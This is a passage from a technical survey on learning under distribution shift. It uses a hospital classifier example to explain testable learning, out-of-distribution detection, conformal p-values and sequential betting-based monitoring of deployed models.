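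Klivans and colleagues also prove that every TDS learner's error limit must grow in proportion to λ. In their proof, every label is reversed at deployment, which unlabelled inputs can't reveal. The learner must accept when nothing has changed, so it usually accepts after the reversal too and is then wrong about nearly everyone. They call this case contrived because the training data contain no useful information about deployment. Still, a hospital with a certificate also needs a reason to believe that λ is small, such as clinicians' knowledge of what has changed.

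### Abstaining on single patients

Rejecting every new patient because 20% are in doubt is wasteful. In the two-measurement example, the hospital could classify the other 80% and send the patients in the wedges to a clinician. Goldwasser and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020 as PQ learning, where P and Q stand for the training and deployment distributions. The learner outputs a classifier and a selector, which decides whether to use the classifier on a given patient. With high probability, they must meet two conditions:

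- The selector abstains on at most a fraction ε of training inputs.
- At most a fraction ε of deployment inputs are both accepted by the selector and misclassified.

The second fraction is out of all new patients, including those the selector rejects. If ε is 0.05 and the selector accepts 10% of new patients, the classifier could be wrong about half of the accepted patients.

The analysts can easily turn a PQ learner into a TDS learner by running it with a smaller ε and rejecting all the new patients if the selector abstains on too many of them. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved the converse, which they found surprising because a TDS learner's rejection doesn't identify which patients caused it.

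Suppose a TDS learner examines 1,000 patients at a time. It accepts groups of old patients 99% of the time and groups of new ones 50% of the time. If the analysts replace the old patients with new ones one by one, the probability of acceptance falls by 49 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.049 points or more. The analysts can then put any patient in that position and run the learner to get a very weak signal of whether the patient resembles the old population or the new one.

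Boosting is the standard way to combine many weak signals into a strong one. Ordinary boosting reweights the data after each round, which causes a problem here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted patients. Its classifier would then be certified only for the reweighted population. Klivans and colleagues instead use the weak signals to sort patients into separate regions and run the TDS learner again within each region. They stop dividing a region when one of these is true:

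- The TDS learner accepts, so its classifier is safe to use there.
- The region contains almost only new patients, so the selector abstains.
- The region contains almost only old patients, so any prediction will do, because few new patients will be affected.

The procedure takes polynomial time if the TDS learner does, but the number of sorting steps grows with the square of the number of patients the learner uses. For a learner that uses 1,000 patients, the procedure takes millions of sorting steps.

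Sorting also changes the shape of the data in each region, so the TDS learner has to work for any training distribution, not just a Gaussian. Earlier work showed that, with no assumption about the training inputs, PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, which are rules that flag a patient who meets every condition on at least one of several lists. Finding a fast way to learn these formulas is a long-standing open problem. The equivalence extends this hardness to TDS learning, even if no patient lies close to the boundary. A fast certificate for halfspaces from these data therefore requires some assumption about the training inputs, unless DNF formulas turn out to be easy to learn.

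### Asking for labels in advance

The hospital can avoid this obstacle if it can query an expert for the labels of made-up patients before the new ones arrive. Klivans and colleagues give a polynomial-time PQ learner for halfspaces that uses such queries and assumes nothing about the old or new inputs. Lange and Qiao's result that queries hardly help testable learning therefore doesn't extend to distribution shift.

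The analysts generate artificial patients with Gaussian measurements, ask the expert to label them, and average the measurements of those the expert flags. With enough queries, this average points in almost the same direction as the true weights. If the estimated weights are within 0.01 of the true ones, and the analysts rescale each patient's measurements so that their squares add up to 1, the estimated and true weighted sums differ by at most 0.01. Any patient whose estimated sum is above 0.02 or below −0.02 is therefore certain to get the right label. The selector abstains on the rest.

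If most old patients lay close to the boundary, the selector would abstain too often. The algorithm therefore changes coordinates so that a reasonable share of old patients lie far enough from the boundary. It sets those patients aside, changes coordinates again for the rest, and repeats this until at most a fraction ε of the old patients remain. Each new patient goes through the same steps, and the selector abstains only if the patient is too close to the boundary at every step.

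The method relies on noiseless labels. The expert must also be able to judge made-up combinations of measurements, some of which may never occur in a real patient.

### Estimating the error rate directly

Practitioners usually want an estimate of the error rate rather than a yes/no certificate. The oldest approach is importance weighting, which reweights old labelled patients to match the new population. In the geriatric-ward example, where the share of patients over seventy rises from 10% to 60%, each older patient counts six times and each younger one 0.44 times, which gives the correct error rate of 19.6%. The unequal weights make the estimate noisier, so 10,000 old records give about the same precision as 2,600 equally weighted ones. The method assumes that the labelling rule is unchanged and that the old records include every kind of new patient.

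Garg and colleagues (2022) used a model's confidence to estimate its error on deployment inputs. They chose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out cases below it equalled the held-out error rate, then took the share of deployment cases below the same threshold as the estimated error. If the hospital's classifier errs on 8% of held-out patients and 14% of new patients fall below the threshold, the estimate is 14%. The method assumes that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way after the shift. It would miss the errors on the dialysis patients from the earlier example, because the classifier does not use their kidney readings and can be wrong with high confidence. Garg and colleagues also proved that, in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier, so every such method depends on an assumption about the shift.

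Detectron (Ginsberg et al., 2023) works like a practical version of the disagreement region, because its retrained models can disagree with the original only where the training data allow more than one prediction. It raises an alarm but does not estimate an error rate. The alarm indicates harm only if the labelling rule is unchanged and the retrained models disagree mainly where the original could really be wrong.

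Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) bounded a classifier's deployment error using its disagreement with a second model, the critic. They trained the critic to agree with the classifier on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. Suppose the classifier's training error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old patients and 15% of new ones. The bound on the deployment error is then 8% + (15% − 3%) = 20%, plus a margin for sampling error. The bound has no λ because they assume that, from old inputs to new ones, the classifier's error rises no more than its disagreement with the critic does. If guidance reverses every decision, the classifier is wrong on 92% of new patients and the bound fails.

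### Training for the worst case

An analyst who picks the rule with the lowest training error, opt, gets an error bound of opt + λ + discrepancy. Stavropoulos keeps λ but removes opt by training the classifier to meet a different target. For each rule in the class, the analyst subtracts the rule's training error from the share of new patients on which the classifier and the rule disagree. The largest difference is the shift multiaccuracy error, which the analyst can estimate without deployment labels.

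The classifier's deployment error is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ. Suppose the rule that achieves λ errs on 5% of old patients and 7% of new ones, so λ is 12%, and the shift multiaccuracy error is 1%. The classifier disagrees with that rule on at most 6% of new patients, so it errs on at most 13% of them, which is 1% + λ. If nothing has shifted and opt is 10%, λ is 20%. The older bound is then 30%, and the new one is 20% plus a small error.

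A classifier with a better bound can be less accurate. Suppose 30% of patients need follow-up and the measurements contain no information about which ones. A classifier that flags 30% of patients at random has zero multiaccuracy error when there is no shift, but it is wrong 42% of the time, whereas flagging nobody is wrong 30% of the time. The random classifier protects against the worst possible deployment labels but is less accurate when there is no shift.

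Stavropoulos also defines a version of TDS learning that accepts only if the shift multiaccuracy error is small. He proves that, for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, statistical-query algorithms need at least d^Ω(1/ε) time. The hospital must still assume that λ is small.

### Telling new patients from faulty records

All these estimates depend on what caused the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a fault in how the software records it. Suppose more kidney readings at the hospital are zero than before. Patients may be sicker, or a laboratory feed may have failed, leaving the software to fill the gaps with zeros. Importance weighting assumes the first explanation, so it gives more weight to old patients with readings of zero. Another estimator, based on optimal transport,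 assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels.

Leest and colleagues compared the two methods on a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. They estimated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When users really became less active, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average and optimal transport by 0.41. When a failed database join set activity to zero for half the users, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. Assuming that the score hadn't changed was off by 0.09 in that case, so importance weighting made the estimate worse.

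Their own method handles both causes. The hospital's analysts would use software logs to find how often the feed failed, blank out the same share of kidney readings in the old labelled records, and run the classifier on the result. They would also reweight the old patients, using only measurements that the fault didn't affect. The method assumes that the logs record every fault, and that once these measurements are known, the relationship between the other measurements and the label is unchanged.

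Leest and colleagues tested the methods on the 12 datasets of TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with built-in differences between populations, such as region. They added recording faults and measured how many percentage points each accuracy estimate was from the true accuracy.

| Estimate | With missing values | With changed coding or units |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy hasn't changed | 3.4 | 3.3 |
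| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Both causes modelled | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Modelling both causes gave half the error of assuming no change, but the method had a large advantage because the researchers specified which faults they had added. When they added four faults at once and specified only some of them, the estimates got worse with each fault they left unspecified.

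They also followed the subscriber model over twelve weeks, adding five faults. The combined estimate was closer on average than importance weighting, but it missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall would have happened even without the added faults, and the share of users who left nearly doubled at the same time. The cause of the fall is unknown, and the labels that revealed it took 37 days to arrive.

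## Screening single inputs for being out of distribution

An estimate of a classifier's error rate over all new patients doesn't show which patients it can't classify reliably. Suppose one record in a thousand comes from a children's ward, and the training data contained no children. These records barely change the overall error rate, but the classifier's answers for them may be worthless. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection examines each input separately and flags those that look unlike the training data. This section calls an input foreign if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution, as the children's records do.

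A detector consists of a score, a threshold and an action. The score is a number computed from the input, and it is higher for inputs that resemble the training data. To set the threshold, the analysts score held-out records from the training population and choose the value that 5% of the scores fall below. The action is what the hospital does when a new patient scores below the threshold, such as withholding the classifier's answer and asking a clinician to decide.

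The analysts can set the false-alarm rate using only the held-out records. To measure the detection rate, they need out-of-distribution inputs, and the measured rate applies only to the kind they collected.

### What the scores measure

Most detectors reuse a trained classifier. A neural network classifier turns an input into a list of numbers called features, then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for each class. The simplest detection score is the largest of these probabilities, which measures how clearly one class stands out from the others.

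The energy score uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of 10, 4 and 4 and logits of 2, −4 and −4 both give a largest softmax probability of about 0.995. The logarithm is 10.0 for the first input and 2.0 for the second, so the second rates as less familiar by the energy score.

Other scores measure distance in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average of the nearest class, dividing the deviation in each direction by the spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within a class, a deviation of 0.5 is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second.

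Confidence and distance scores can give opposite results. Suppose the hospital's classifier converts its weighted total t into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and a units error puts a reading with a weight of 0.5 at 30 standard deviations above average. The error adds 15 to the total, so the classifier will usually be more than 99.99% confident about a patient with an impossible reading. A patient with ordinary readings on the boundary gets a confidence of 50%. A distance score computed from the 20 measurements would flag the first patient and accept the second.

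### Why foreign inputs can have a higher likelihood

A generative model estimates the probability density of the inputs, and analysts can use the density at a new input as its score. Flagging inputs with a low density can miss foreign inputs, because they can have a higher density than in-distribution ones even when the model is exactly right.

Suppose the hospital's 20 measurements are independent standard Gaussians. The density then depends only on the sum of the squared readings and is highest where that sum is zero. Among real patients, the sum averages 20. If a failed laboratory feed fills in every reading with its average, the record's sum is zero and its density is e^10, or about 22,000, times that of a patient whose sum is 20. Yet almost no real patient is near average on all 20 readings, because the region where that happens is tiny. Records from a foreign population whose readings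 have half the normal standard deviation also tend to have high densities. Their sums average 5, and a record with a sum of 5 has a higher density than 99.97% of real patients.

Analysts can respond by also flagging unusually high densities, which tests whether an input is typical rather than whether it is probable. But "typical" has several definitions, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the choice between them can be arbitrary and can greatly affect the result. Density also depends on the scale of measurement, so different patients may have the highest density if the hospital records a reading as its logarithm.

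The probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio between its density under the foreign distribution and its density under the training distribution. This ratio doesn't depend on the units, but a model of the training data gives only the second density. In an example from the same paper, training inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true training density gives an AUROC of 0.86, so a random foreign input looks more foreign than a random training input 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, gives 0.92 because it scores larger inputs as more foreign, which is the best possible ranking here. The true density also scores very negative inputs as foreign, although they almost never are.

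Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real models. They fitted Gaussians to a network's features for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then made the fit worse by moving the estimated covariances towards the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

### Conformal p-values

Whatever the score, analysts can convert it into a p-value with a known false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use m calibration records, which come from the training population but played no part in training the score. The p-value of a new patient is

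p = (1 + number of calibration records that score no higher than the patient) / (m + 1).

With 999 calibration records, a patient who scores above exactly 19 of them and ties with none has a p-value of 20/1,000, or 0.02.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, so the patient is equally likely to have any rank among them and has a 5% chance of ranking in the lowest 50. A detector that flags p-values of at most 0.05 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the data. This guarantee holds even if the score is a random number, but such a detector would also flag only 5% of out-of-distribution inputs.

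The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and the hospital has only one. For a continuous score and 999 calibration records, the actual rate usually lies between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 records, it exceeds 10% about one time in 40. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct larger p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 records and a chosen share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 rises to about 0.038, so the detector loses some power.

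The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose a detector flags 3% of patients under seventy and 23% of those over seventy, or 5% of the original patients overall. After the hospital takes over the geriatric ward, the detector flags 15% of patients, although the training data included patients of every kind it now sees. *ConfHit* (2026) cites extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift, but these require the analysts to know or estimate how the mix of patients has changed.

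Nothing in the guarantee concerns the patients whom the detector accepts, whereas PQ learning limits how many of them the classifier gets wrong.

### How often an alarm is right

When foreign inputs are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of foreign inputs and flags 5% of normal ones, and one input in 1,000 is foreign. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are foreign, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct.

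The detector is more useful for the inputs it accepts. Only five of the 94,910 inputs it doesn't flag are foreign, or about one in 19,000, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. Whether that justifies 5,090 reviews depends on how much harm an undetected foreign input could do.

A stricter threshold makes alarms more reliable but misses more out-of-distribution inputs. If the scores of both groups are Gaussian with equal spread, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces the detection rate from 95% to 58%, and about 37% of alarms are then right. The smallest possible conformal p-value with m calibration records is 1/(m + 1), so a 0.1% threshold requires at least 999 records.

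If inputs arrive in batches, analysts can limit the share of false alarms with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. To keep the expected share of normal patients among those flagged below 20%, they sort the p-values of N patients, find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.2k/N, and flag the k patients with the smallest p-values. The p-values depend on one another because they share the same calibration records, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits the expected share of false alarms on average over calibration sets. The procedure needs many calibration records when foreign inputs are rare. To flag ten patients out of 10,000, for example, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0002, which requires at least 4,999 calibration records.

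### When a detector can be learned

The learner in OOD detection sees no foreign inputs, so it may be unable to find a good detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider families of pairs, where each pair is a training distribution and a foreign distribution. Detection is learnable for a family if some learner's error approaches the lowest error in its class of detectors as the training sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family. They prove that detection is not learnable for the family of all pairs, unless the class of detectors is trivial.

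Overlap between normal and foreign inputs is enough to prevent learning. Suppose 20% of normal patients and 50% of foreign ones have the same set of measurements, and all other measurements separate the two groups perfectly. If 10% of inputs are foreign, accepting the shared set causes errors on 5% of all inputs, and flagging it causes errors on 18%. If 90% are foreign, accepting it causes errors on 45% and flagging it on 2%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell from them how many foreign inputs will arrive. Even if it chooses at random, its expected error will be at least about 10 percentage points above the best possible in one of the two cases.

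Detection can fail even without overlap. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning, but Fang and colleagues prove that even then, OOD detection is impossible for the family of all non-overlapping pairs if there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector may accept and every input can be flagged by some detector. The foreign inputs may lie in the gaps between training records, and no finite sample shows which gaps a detector can safely accept inputs from.

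They also state that if the inputs are bounded and only finitely many training distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when the class of rules meets a compatibility condition. For each training distribution, a single rule in the class must be nearly as good as possible both on normal inputs and on every kind of foreign input that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

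Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of success. Under uniform learnability, the analysts can calculate in advance how many records are enough for every pair in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner always finishes and probably returns a good detector, but the number of records it needs depends on the unknown distribution. The table shows what they prove when the two kinds of input don't overlap.

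| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates normal and foreign inputs | Yes | If normal inputs also lie in a region of known diameter |
| One of the two densities is smooth, with known limits on how fast it changes | Yes | If normal inputs also lie in a region of known diameter |
| Normal inputs occupy a convex region | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
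| Normal inputs occupy a convex region and have a density | Yes | Not with two or more features, even in a region of known diameter |

The finding in the first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result and disproves a conjecture that Fang and colleagues made in 2022. In the counterexample, each detector flags a single point between 0 and 1 and accepts the rest. This class of detectors has VC dimension 1, but training data can't show which unseen points the foreign inputs will occupy.

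The second row describes far-OOD detection, which assumes that foreign inputs are always more than a distance τ from every possible normal input. A simple detector accepts a new patient only when they are within τ of some training record. It therefore never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training records fill the normal region. Filling that region can take a very large number of records because, with 20 measurements, covering a ball of radius 2τ takes at least 2^20 (about a million) balls of radius τ.

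Near-OOD detection has no such minimum distance, but smoothness can take its place. If the foreign density is zero at every normal input and can't rise abruptly, few foreign inputs lie very close to normal ones, so the detector can use small balls. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have properties like these. However, the hospital can't use its training records to confirm a minimum distance, because that distance depends on foreign inputs that nobody has collected.

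### Near and far cases in benchmarks

Benchmarks usually report FPR@95, the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. This is the detector's miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector that flags inputs at random has an FPR@95 of 95%.

The hardest recent tests use inputs that are close to the training distribution. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k, whose photographs are labelled with 1,000 classes. An earlier relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images without a class. Annotators confirmed that 655 of these show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did show one of the classes, and the annotators couldn't agree confidently enough on a label for the remaining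 980.

They then tried 21 scores on each of eight supervised classifiers. The lowest miss rate was 64.4%, for a version of the Mahalanobis distance on features from DINOv3, a network with 7 billion parameters. For the much older ResNet50, the lowest miss rate was 80.2%. No method in the study, including those that compare images with text labels, missed less than 51%. Supervised detectors had a miss rate 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked collection. The new benchmark is harder than a random sample of out-of-distribution photographs would be, because human checkers had once accepted every image in it as a member of one of the 1,000 classes.

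Inputs far from the training data are usually easier to detect, but detectors can fail on them too. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on Textures, a collection of surface patterns. On its striped patterns, scores based on logits did about as well as chance. They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uncertain predictions on out-of-distribution images. This helped a network trained on ordinary photographs detect most other kinds of image, but not handwritten digits, which probably look too different from the images it was trained on.

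A very low result can also come from a faulty benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector that was supposed to flag memos among other business documents. The detector's training data had included the memos, so it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the models, the same detector scored 0.911 and the plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937.

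He proposes a check for this mistake. It flags a case when a classifier trained with labels can separate the supposedly foreign class almost perfectly but every detector trained without them has an AUROC below 0.65. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only one, a near pair that is probably just hard.

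### Text inputs

Detectors for text also have difficulty with near cases. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, after training it to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on the collection it was trained for. Scores based on its uncertainty missed more than 95% of sentence pairs from a second collection for the same task, which is no better than flagging at random, and more than 92% of inputs from a question-answering collection.

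In Balachandran's experiments on newsgroup posts, detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60 when the out-of-distribution posts were about Macintosh hardware. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds of post reached 0.88, so the model's internal signals contained information that the detectors did not use.

For models that write text, detectors can also score how improbable the output is under the model. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares this approach with distance-based scores on a news summariser. All these models were trained for one narrow task, so it is fairly clear which inputs count as out of distribution. The results don't carry over directly to a general chatbot, whose training text covers most subjects.

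### Foreign inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that detectors fail because they measure the wrong thing. The hospital wants to know whether an input comes from another distribution, but confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and distance scores measure whether the input has unusual features. A network can learn to tell cats from trucks and airplanes without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues trained such a network, the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

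A better distance measure can't fully solve this. Selecting the most informative directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required foreign examples. The directions that worked best for one kind of foreign image also worsened detection of other kinds. Adding an "anything else" class has the same limitation. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as foreign examples recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice.

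Balachandran replies that some poor results come from leaks that a better protocol can remove, but his corrected experiments still support part of the criticism. In 19 clean settings, classifiers with labelled foreign examples had AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap with these classifiers. Another reply comes from the learnability results, which show that detection without foreign examples can succeed when the two kinds of input are far enough apart.

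A separate criticism is that the hospital should care less about whether an input is out of distribution than about whether the classifier will get it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for judging monitors by how well they discard wrong predictions. In their experiments, comparing monitors on OOD detection did not identify the best one for catching errors.

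An OOD detector can identify every foreign patient and still miss most of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier errs on 8% of normal patients and 50% of foreign ones, and one patient in 1,000 is foreign, its overall error rate is 8.04%. A perfect OOD detector would reduce this only to 8%, because nearly all the mistakes are on normal patients. Softmax confidence may catch many of those mistakes, since misclassified patients tend to lie near the decision boundary, even though it is a poor way to tell whether a patient is foreign. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting a model's failures.

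Detecting foreign inputs still matters when they belong to a class the model doesn't know, because every answer it can give is wrong. A monitor that learns from past mistakes may miss these inputs, since the old records contain no examples of them. In the dialysis-unit example, a distance score computed from all 20 measurements could flag the patients with extreme kidney readings, but a score computed from the classifier's weighted total could not, because the total ignores those readings.

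## Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs

Screening patients one at a time can't show that the classifier has started to make more mistakes on ordinary patients. To detect this, the analysts have to keep testing as new cases arrive. Suppose the hospital sees 27 new patients a day and tests each day's records for a shift at the 5% level. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, a year of testing produces about 18 false alarms.

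A Bonferroni correction for 365 tests lowers each test's significance level to 0.014%. A measurement's daily average then has to move by about 0.73 standard deviations to trigger an alarm, compared with 0.38 without the correction. Each test also leaves out the evidence from earlier days, so a small but lasting shift could go unnoticed all year.

Testing all the accumulated data each day uses the earlier evidence but still produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of 1,000 cases whose true average never changed and recomputed a standard 90% lower confidence bound as the cases arrived. The bound had soon exceeded the true average at least once in more than 10% of the streams.

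### Betting against the guarantee

Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating monitoring as a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new case at odds that are fair if the assumption holds. While it holds, no strategy can make her wealth grow on average, so a large gain is evidence against the assumption. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) credits Shafer and Vovk with popularising this approach.

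Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that if the assumption holds, her wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has 100. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so her average wealth is still at most 1. If she reached 100 more than 1% of the time, those games alone would push the average above 1. The analysts can therefore check her wealth after every patient, for as long as they like, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

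Suppose the guarantee claims an error rate of at most 5%, the true rate has risen to 10%, and the hospital learns the correct label of every patient. Each result multiplies the bettor's wealth by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result at an error rate of 10% divided by its probability at 5%. A mistake multiplies the wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses on average.

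At a true rate of 10%, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207 per case. The logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so an alarm takes about 223 labelled cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 160. A single test planned in advance at the 1% level would need about 230 cases for 80% power, but the analysts could look at its result only once.

*Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) traces the rule of choosing bets that make the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average to a 1956 report by Kelly. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any bet, but a badly chosen one may never raise an alarm. If the true error rate is 7% and the bettor bets on 10%, the logarithm of her wealth falls by about 0.002 per case on average, so her wealth shrinks in the long run. To guard against this, she can split her initial wealth equally between bets on 10% and 7%.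 An alarm then takes about 1,400 cases if the true rate is 7%. If the true rate is 10%, it takes about 257 cases, compared with 223 if she had bet everything on 10%.

She can also change her bets as she learns, as long as she places each one before seeing the case. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses this freedom to monitor generative AI systems, where analysts rarely know in advance which measure a shift will affect.

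The guarantee for this bet requires only that the classifier has at most a 5% chance of misjudging each case, given all the earlier results, so the cases don't have to be independent. Repeated scores for one patient violate this condition. If the monitor counts every score as a new case and the classifier misjudges one patient seven times in a row, the wealth doubles seven times, from 1 to 128, and triggers an alarm.

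### Changes that come late or slowly

While the assumption holds, the bettor gradually loses her wealth. After 1,000 cases at an error rate of 5%, she typically has less than a millionth of her starting wealth. If the error rate then rises to 10%, she needs about 1,030 more cases to reach 100 times her starting wealth.

The CUSUM procedure solves this by dividing her current wealth by its lowest earlier value and raising an alarm when the ratio reaches a threshold c. With c = 10,000, the alarm comes about 446 cases after the rise to 10%, however long the system has been running. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure divides her current wealth by each earlier value and adds up the ratios.

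These procedures have a weaker guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen. The average wait for one is at least c cases, or about a year for the hospital with c = 10,000, but individual waits can be much shorter. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure in *Retrain or not retrain*, with c set to one million and no change in the data. The average wait was 1.125 million cases, but half the false alarms came within 781,000.

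A gradual change takes longer to detect. Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 10% over 2,000 cases. The bet on 10% typically keeps losing until the rate passes about 7.2%, nearly 900 cases into the climb. With c = 10,000, CUSUM typically raises an alarm after roughly 1,900 cases, when the rate is already 9.7%.

### Conformal test martingales

When labels are unavailable, the bettor can bet against exchangeability using the inputs alone. Each new patient gets a score, such as the distance to the nearest training record, and a conformal p-value based on how that score ranks among those seen so far. If the records are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bettor bets against this pattern, and the resulting wealth over time is called a conformal test martingale, where "martingale" is the mathematical term for a fair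 game.

Vovk and colleagues use three bets. The first multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 − p, which increases it when p-values are small. The second multiplies it by 0.5 + p, which increases it when they are large, and the third leaves it unchanged. All three multipliers average 1 if p is uniform. The bettor starts with a third of her wealth on each bet and redistributes 1% of the total after every case, so that she can respond if the direction of the shift changes.

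The bettor may use only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if she used the full data, no game that is fair under exchangeability could gain or lose anything. Her bet would have to be fair whatever distribution the next patient came from, which is only possible if the payoff is the same for every patient.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wine-quality data by training models on white wines and then switching the stream to red ones. They raised an alarm when the wealth reached 100. With a distance score that ignored the quality ratings, the median delay was 29 wines. The other scores used the true ratings, and their median delays ranged from 55 wines, for the signed errors of a neural network, to 720, for the absolute errors of a support vector model. More than a quarter of the runs with that last score ended without an alarm.

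In some runs the wealth stopped growing partway through the red wines. New cases join the pool that later cases are ranked against, so red wines gradually come to look normal. An exchangeability monitor that misses a change early on may therefore never detect it.

The fastest alarm may not be the most useful, because the distance score responds to any change in the inputs, including harmless ones. Ordinary routines can also break exchangeability, for example when night-time patients differ from daytime ones. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding test cases in randomly shuffled batches, so the hospital could shuffle each week's patients.

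### Raising an alarm only when error has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the error rate itself and ignore changes that don't raise it by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound on the old error rate and a lower bound on the error rate in deployment. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so they can update it with every label. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

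The hospital's classifier erred on 8% of 10,000 held-out cases, so the upper bound is 9.4%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound passes 11.4%. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

In one experiment on corrupted images of handwritten digits, the tolerance was 10 percentage points. Only one type of corruption, moving the digit within the image, consistently triggered an alarm, although people can still read such digits easily. When fog was added to photographs, only the densest level consistently reduced the coverage of a model's prediction sets by more than the 5-point tolerance.

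The method allows the error rate to drift, but it then tracks the average error since deployment began, which responds slowly to a late change. If the hospital's classifier errs on 8% of its first 5,000 patients and 20% of later ones, the average takes nearly 2,000 more patients to pass 11.4%, and allowing for sampling error makes the delay longer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a method to detect the change directly. Its expected delay is shorter when the error has risen more.

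### Adapting to mild shift

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to keep the speed of conformal martingales while avoiding alarms for mild covariate shift. One martingale monitors the inputs alone. When it detects a shift, the method starts training a domain classifier and uses its output to reweight the old cases. A main martingale then uses the weighted cases to compute p-values for the model's prediction errors. It raises an alarm if the labelling rule has changed or if the weights don't describe the shift correctly.

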